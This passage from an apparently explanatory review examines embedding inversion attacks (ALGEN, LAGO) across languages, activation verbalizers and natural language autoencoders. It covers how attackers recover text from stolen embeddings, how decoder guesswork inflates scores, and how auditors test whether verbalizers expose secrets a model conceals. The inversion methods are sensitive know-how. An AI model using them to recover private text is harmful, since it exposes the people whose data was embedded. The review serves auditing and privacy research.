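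Repeated correction can't fix the problem. ME5 does keep some information about the language, since the embeddings of the German drafts and the Chinese originals formed separate clusters. But a corrector trained only on German hasn't learned to write Chinese, even if the difference between the two embeddings clearly shows that the draft is in the wrong language.

Chen, Biswas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which languages would appear in the output. Adding information about script, writing direction, language family and word order improved its predictions, while adding the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction made them worse. The model did not predict how much content an inverter recovers. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) measures language confusion in the same inverters and compares it with their BLEU scores.

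### Why word overlap undercounts

Most scores in this field count matching words, so a correct reconstruction in another language scores close to zero. Chen and colleagues, who developed ALGEN, give the example of the French text "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone", which an inverter returned in English as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two share no words, so ROUGE-L is zero.

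They then translated the output into French before scoring it, which gave "un composé chimique composé de carbone". Three words now match in the same order: "un", "composé" and "carbone". That is three of the six words in the output and three of the nine in the original:

$$P = \tfrac{3}{6}, \qquad R = \tfrac{3}{9}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.40$$

Translation raises the score from 0 to 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of the remaining loss reflects missing information, since the reconstruction omits that the compound is organic and that it contains only carbon.

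Chen, Lent and Bjerva had used the same remedy for ME5. The table gives BLEU before and after translation, with single scores where the inverter had trained on the language of the texts:

| Inverter trained on | English texts | French texts | German texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.5 | 4.6 → 12.4 | 5.6 → 6.7 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| French | 5.4 → 7.3 | 74.5 | 4.3 → 6.4 | 5.9 → 13.7 |
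| German | 8.1 → 9.6 | 4.5 → 10.4 | 69.5 | 4.6 → 11.0 |
| Spanish | 4.7 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 9.6 | 4.0 → 5.6 | 80.0 |

Translation more than doubled some of the scores, but the best was 13.7, compared with 48.5 to 80.0 for inverters used on their own language. Even after translation, BLEU somewhat understates how much of the text was recovered, because a translator may choose a synonym of the original word. For example, one test sentence said that Ford faced calls to recall 1.3 million SUVs over exhaust fumes. The German inverter's output, translated into English, says that Ford is appealing to recall 1.3 million SUVs "over fume". This contains nearly all the facts but has a BLEU of only 30.

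Other reconstructions of the same sentence had errors that translation couldn't fix. Given the Spanish version, the German inverter wrote 1.3 billion SUVs instead of 1.3 million. Given the French version, it wrote that readers should miss a deregistration. A reader would learn from these outputs that the text was about Ford and SUVs, but couldn't rely on the rest.

### ALGEN across languages

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN's fitted map in the same four languages, using mMarco's passages in each of them. They trained a local decoder on each language and fitted the map with 1,000 known pairs. These are the ROUGE-L scores for T5 embeddings, before and after translation where the two languages differ:

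| Decoder trained on | English texts | French texts | German texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.29 | 12.57 → 15.15 | 5.54 → 6.24 | 13.31 → 13.64 |
| French | 8.67 → 12.04 | 31.01 | 2.40 → 3.65 | 13.72 → 14.56 |
| German | 15.72 → 15.81 | 15.56 → 15.62 | 13.04 | 16.63 → 16.72 |
| Spanish | 6.56 → 11.05 | 11.33 → 12.38 | 2.18 → 3.13 | 31.83 |

The English decoder lost more than half of its score on French and Spanish, and about four fifths on German. The other four target encoders gave similar results, with scores of 10 to 12 on French and 4 to 5 on German. Translation helped, but by at most 4.5 points for T5, so language confusion alone does not explain most of the loss.

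The German decoder, oddly, scored higher on the other three languages than on German, and translating its output barely changed its scores. If it had written good German, translation into English should have raised the score considerably. Either the output was already in the right language, or translation could do little to improve it. German also scored lowest without any transfer, with 24.77 on the local encoder's own embeddings compared with 53 to 54 for the other languages. Something may have gone wrong with the German training or test texts.

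It's hard to say how many of these scores are better than chance. In ALGEN's English tests, random vectors scored about 7 to 12, and many of the cross-lingual scores are in that range or below it. However, chance scores are lower when the output and the original are in different languages, because few common words can match. *LAGO* (2025) shows this in a test where embeddings had so much noise that they had little or no similarity to the correct ones. An English decoder still scored about 13 to 14 on English texts, but no more than 2.5 on French and 1.0 on German.

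An untranslated score of 12.57 on French may therefore be well above chance. Output translated into French, however, can match common French words by accident, just as English output matches English ones. The translated score of 15.15 should be judged against a baseline for French output, which could be as high as the 12 to 14 seen in English. Chen and colleagues report no such baseline for mMarco. Until someone runs random vectors through the same decoders and translator, these scores are weak evidence that inverters recover much of the text across languages.

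Chen and colleagues argue that English output makes matters worse for the victims, since an attacker may not be able to read the original language. That is true if the output is accurate, but an attacker who can't read the original also can't easily notice a changed number or name.

### Fitting the maps for related languages together

ALGEN needs known pairs, and an attacker may have only a few in any one language. LAGO extends ALGEN by fitting a separate map for each language while keeping the maps of similar languages close together. A few pairs in Spanish can then help fit the map for Portuguese.

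The first step is to build a graph in which each language is a point and a line connects any two languages whose distance is below a threshold. The researchers tried two measures of distance, one based on vocabulary and one on grammar. By the grammatical measure, English and French are 0.46 apart, English and Italian 0.51, and French and Italian 0.55. A threshold of 0.47 would connect only English and French, and one of 0.56 would connect all three pairs.

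The second step fits all the maps at once. With $E_V$, $E_A$ and $W$ as in ALGEN, but a separate set for each language $i$, one version of LAGO minimises

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert E_{A,i} - E_{V,i}W_i\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

subject to the condition that for every connected pair of languages

$$\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert_{\max} \le \epsilon$$

The sum is ALGEN's squared error for each language plus a small penalty on large entries. The condition means that no entry in one map may differ from the same entry in a connected map by more than $\epsilon$, which the researchers set to 0.01. The other version drops this condition and adds a penalty to the sum instead:

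$$\eta\sum_i\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert_{\text{sum}}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of languages connected to $i$, and the norm is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps' entries. This version, called total variation, allows large differences if they reduce the error enough.

For example, suppose each map is a single number. The French pairs alone give 0.9, the Italian pairs alone give 0.5, and the correct value for both is 0.7. If the two maps may differ by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$ and both languages count equally, the best joint solution is 0.75 for French and 0.65 for Italian, both much closer to 0.7. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the two languages share one map. If it is 0.4 or more, the limit has no effect, and the method is the same as ALGEN except for the penalty on large entries.

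The researchers tested LAGO on English, German, French, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. They used a decoder trained on English, with mT5 as the main target encoder. Fitting all seven maps took two to five minutes. These are the ROUGE-L scores for French texts, using the graph based on vocabulary:

| Known pairs per language | ALGEN | LAGO, limited differences | LAGO, total variation | Best gain over ALGEN |
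|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.07 | 10.14 | 10.87 | 8% |
| 100 | 10.47 | 11.09 | 11.59 | 11% |
| 300 | 10.22 | 12.31 | 11.46 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 12.07 | 12.49 | 12.30 | 3% |

The researchers describe the improvement with ten pairs as 10% to 20%, but for French it was 8% at most, or 0.8 points. The largest gain came with 300 pairs, when LAGO did slightly better than ALGEN with 1,000. All the differences are small in absolute terms, and adding one or two points to a score of ten barely changes what an attacker could read.

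The comparison also doesn't show that language similarity causes the gain. With ten pairs per language, LAGO draws on 70 pairs in total, while ALGEN fits the French map to ten. The two encoders are the same for every language, so one matrix fitted to all 70 pairs might do just as well, and the researchers don't report such a baseline. LAGO worked about equally well with both measures of distance, which the researchers interpret as robustness. It could also mean that sharing pairs matters more than which languages share them.

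The English decoder did better than a Spanish one on German texts. The researchers partly attribute this to the direct link between English and German in their graph, but the English decoder also did better with ALGEN, which uses no graph. For T5 embeddings of German texts, ALGEN scored 5.54 with the English decoder and 2.18 with the Spanish one.

An attacker who knows or suspects the language can do better than LAGO by training a new ALGEN decoder for that language. This requires only public text and takes a few hours for French. With 1,000 known pairs and mT5 as the target, Chen and colleagues' French decoder scored 24.60 on French texts, about twice LAGO's best result with an English decoder.

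## Telling recovered text from the decoder's own guesses

An English decoder that receives a badly mapped French embedding still writes fluent English, and some of it matches the original by chance. This can make a failed transfer look partly successful. It can happen in any transfer because a decoder learns what texts usually look like as well as how to turn vectors into text, and it relies on those patterns when a vector contains little information it can use.

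Suppose a decoder trained on hospital notes receives a useless vector. The original note is "A 62-year-old man with chest pain and a history of diabetes", and the decoder writes "A 70-year-old woman with severe headache and a history of hypertension". Every fact about the patient is wrong, but six of the eleven words match in order if each age counts as one word, so ROUGE-L is 55 out of 100. ALGEN's best ROUGE-L score with a fitted map was lower.

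An attacker who can query the target encoder can embed the decoder's output and compare the result with the stolen vector. Auditors often have nothing to compare the output with, because even when they know the input text, they are usually looking for something it doesn't contain, such as a fact the model is concealing. They therefore depend on control experiments, which measure what the decoder writes without the right vector.

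### What a decoder can answer without the hidden state

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes a set of these controls. The researchers removed or replaced the adapter and the tuned decoder, then repeated the test:

| Version | What the decoder works from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base decoder | The question alone | Poor, especially on facts |
| Random adapter | The question and soft tokens from an untrained adapter | No better |
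| First-stage adapter | The question and soft tokens from an adapter trained only to reconstruct text | Slightly better |
| Tuned decoder alone | The question and its training on other questions | Much better on classification, weak on facts and gist |
| Full system | The question, its training and the hidden state | Best on facts and gist |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of this pattern. One classification question asks what overall evaluation a text expresses about "the film", which reveals that the text is a film review. A decoder trained on thousands of such questions can write a passable answer without any hidden state. The gist questions come from a pool of 51 general requests, such as asking for the main idea, and reveal nothing about the text.

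This makes some of the transfer results less impressive. Qwen3-4B's classification score on Llama's hidden states was close to the score of Llama's own decoder, but much of it may not depend on the hidden states. The loss on facts is more informative because the decoder couldn't guess those answers.

Word overlap also exaggerates success on comprehension questions. When Qwen3-4B read its own hidden states, its answers to these questions scored 0.297 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.233 for factual questions. But the two language models that graded samples of the answers rated only 40% to 54% of the comprehension answers at least partly right about the topic, compared with 64% to 70% of the factual ones.

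In another control, the researchers trained the system with each hidden state paired with the wrong text. Such a system can learn the usual style and subjects of the training texts but not which hidden state belongs to which text, so it is a stricter control than an untrained adapter, whose output may confuse the decoder. The researchers draw no separate conclusion from this control in their written analysis.

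They also describe two common kinds of error. When the adapter aligns the spaces poorly, the decoder can write fluent text unrelated to the input. When the hidden state has lost some detail, the decoder may confuse similar people or things. The second kind is harder to notice because the text is still on the right subject.

### When the input text is enough

Even a verbalizer that does use the hidden state may reveal nothing new about the target model, because the hidden state contains much of the input text and the decoder could answer from that text and its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this explanation in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025). They define privileged information as anything that someone can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

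They used six kinds of question from earlier benchmarks, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each verbalized their own hidden states, using either latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer, or Patchscopes, which doesn't. For comparison, the same models answered from the input text alone. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
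|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the plain text on average, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a verbalizer found privileged information. Li and colleagues then trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages, used it to reconstruct the input from Llama's hidden states, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Accuracy averaged over the six kinds of question was again 0.64, so LIT could have reached its score by recovering the text and answering from it.

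Given one hidden state instead of the whole sequence, the best combination of inverter and ordinary Llama averaged about 0.31, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes produces an answer for every layer of the verbalizer and is scored as correct if any of them is right.

This makes the results across model families look worse. When Ministral verbalized Llama's hidden states with LIT, its average accuracy was about 0.08. Ministral could answer most of the questions when given the text itself, scoring 0.68, so the transfer must have failed to convey even which country or athlete the text mentioned.

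Li and colleagues also tested cases where the verbalizer and the target had different factual knowledge. When the verbalizer had knowledge the target lacked, it would make up an answer from that knowledge. This is a particular risk with a borrowed decoder. Larger decoders generally scored better in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, but they also have more knowledge of their own that an auditor could mistake for the target's.

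### Evidence that verbalizers find more than the text

Inverters are meant to recover the input text, so the objection doesn't apply to them in the same way as it does to claims that a verbalizer has found something else. There are two main replies to the objection.

One way to tell recovered text from the decoder's own guesses is to test it on secrets that researchers fine-tune into a model. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracles recovered such secrets even though the conversation didn't contain them. Torrielli and colleagues' results with Taboo models are similar evidence, since the prompts didn't reveal the secret word.

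The other reply comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November 2026. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blog's author, the period a prose passage dates from, or the native language of an essay's author. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B read either the document or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's hidden states at several points in the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings.

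This shows that descriptions can be more useful to a model than the text they describe. It doesn't show that the information was missing from the text, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the document. The NLA was also first trained on descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of its skill at spotting such traits may come from Claude. Testing an NLA with the same early training but mismatched hidden states would help separate the effect of that training from what the NLA reads in the hidden states.

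Verbalizers are less successful at explaining why a model behaved as it did. The same paper cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues that tested how well several methods, including NLAs, could predict whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None did better than a method given only the transcript.

### Invented quotations

NLA descriptions often quote words that aren't in the text. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text is about an event that offers Cornell gift cards, and it breaks off as the Korean Language Program explains that it wants to "raise awareness of" something. The NLA's description got the subject and the last few words nearly right, but it wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, and it quoted a sentence beginning "We hope this event" that isn't in the text.

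Audrey Anurin examined such quotations in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. According to Denamganaï's summary, Anurin found that the released NLAs largely summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations. One model's reconstructor could still use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, but reconstruction quality fell by roughly 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added.

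This is encouraging for transfer but also makes it easier to misjudge. If a description is mainly a summary of the text, another model's reconstructor can use it without learning anything specific to the first model. A good reconstruction may then show only that the topic was preserved. The category test of the borrowed NLA in *One Adapter Pair per Model* has the same limitation.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

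Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested whether a description has to be true to be useful for reconstruction. An NLA normally starts by learning from descriptions that Claude writes after reading the text. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in this way and another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Both then went through the usual reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts:

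| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Fraction of variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two NLAs reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, but one wrote about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less truthful. A high fraction of variance explained is therefore poor evidence that a description is correct.

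Part of the explanation may be that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few correct words. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, and it still reached 0.67. The false claims may also follow patterns that the reconstructor learns to decode.

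They used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so 7.6% is not a typical rate for NLAs. They report that for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about people or things and 24% of claims about details. As with foreign decoders, claims about the general subject are much more reliable than claims about specifics. The Opus 4.6 NLA's fraction of variance explained was only 0.61.

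Training can reduce the number of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, adding a reward for true claims during a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One reported only an academic event involving Korean language or culture at what was "likely" a university. That description would score well on a count of errors, though it contains little information.

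### Telling a true claim from a similar false one

To test whether an NLA's reconstructor can distinguish right details from wrong ones, Denamganaï took descriptions of hidden states from 40 conversations and compared each with eight descriptions from other conversations. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector. In all 320 comparisons, the right description's vector was closer to the real hidden state.

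Another language model then changed a single claim in each description, for example from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. The original now won only 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%, so the result may be no better than chance. Changing the claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 1.78 degrees for lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning and 23.86 degrees for using a description from another conversation.

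The test assumes that the original description is true. If many of its claims are already false, as Zhang and Turner's results suggest, some comparisons are between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour either. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well it recognises true details. The figure also comes from one released NLA. But the contrast with 320 out of 320 shows that an NLA can match every description to its text while the details remain unverified.

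### Correcting a score for guesswork

A raw score combines what an inverter recovered with what its decoder would have got right anyway. A simple correction subtracts the second part and compares the rest with what a native inverter achieves:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{transfer} - \text{random}}{\text{native} - \text{random}}$$

A score of 0 means that the transferred inverter did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that it matched the native one. For ALGEN on T5 embeddings, with 1,000 known pairs, this gives

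$$\frac{45.75 - 7.09}{54.16 - 7.09} = 0.82$$

Chen and colleagues don't use this measure, so the corrected scores here are new calculations from their ROUGE-L figures. With one known pair, ALGEN scored 9.27 on two other encoders, and its score on T5 should be about the same. If so, the corrected score for T5 is 0.05, although the raw score is about a fifth of the raw score with 1,000 pairs.

Even 0.05 is probably too high, since 9.27 most likely measures guesswork. Using 9.27 as the baseline instead of 7.09 lowers the one-pair score to zero but the 1,000-pair score only to 0.81. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for weak results, which are also the most likely to mislead.

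The 0.82 is relative to 54.16, the decoder's score on its own encoder's embeddings, rather than to the score of a native inverter for T5. It therefore measures how much of its performance the decoder kept after the mapping. ALGEN could look worse compared with a good native inverter.

For verbalizers, the best baseline is the tuned decoder without the right hidden state. On the classification questions, Llama's own decoder scored 0.286 and the transferred one 0.277, so the transfer seems to keep 97% of the native score. If the baseline scored 0.25, the transfer would keep only 75% of the native decoder's gain over it. When the native score is this close to the baseline, small random differences can change that percentage a lot, so the test needs many texts or harder questions.

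### Checks for a transferred inverter

An auditor should run these checks on texts they already know, chosen to resemble the ones they want to investigate:

- Before fitting a linear map for an inverter, run the compatibility screen from *One Adapter Pair per Model* on the two models.
- Give the inverter real vectors from the wrong texts and score its output against the right ones. These vectors have a normal length and format, so they make a better baseline than random numbers. If the score barely falls, the decoder is mostly guessing.
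- Train a native inverter for at least one model or layer and calculate the corrected score. Without it, a low score could mean either a bad transfer or a target that reveals little.
- Change one name, number or date in a known text, run the new version through the target model and invert it again. The same detail should change in the output, and the rest should stay roughly the same.
- If a verbalizer seems to reveal something beyond the text, give the text alone to a strong language model and ask it the same question. For a fine-tuned model, also run the verbalizer on the original model and on other fine-tuned copies, to catch words that come up whatever the model is hiding.
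- Measure false alarms. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test for signs that a model knew it was fabricating information, which also flagged about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. Over 10,000 descriptions, that would be about 100 false alarms.

Topics, names, numbers and quotations need separate scores, because an inverter can be reliable on one and poor on another. If it gets the topic of known texts right nine times out of ten but dates only one time in seven, a date it writes for an unknown text is probably wrong, even if the sentence reads well.
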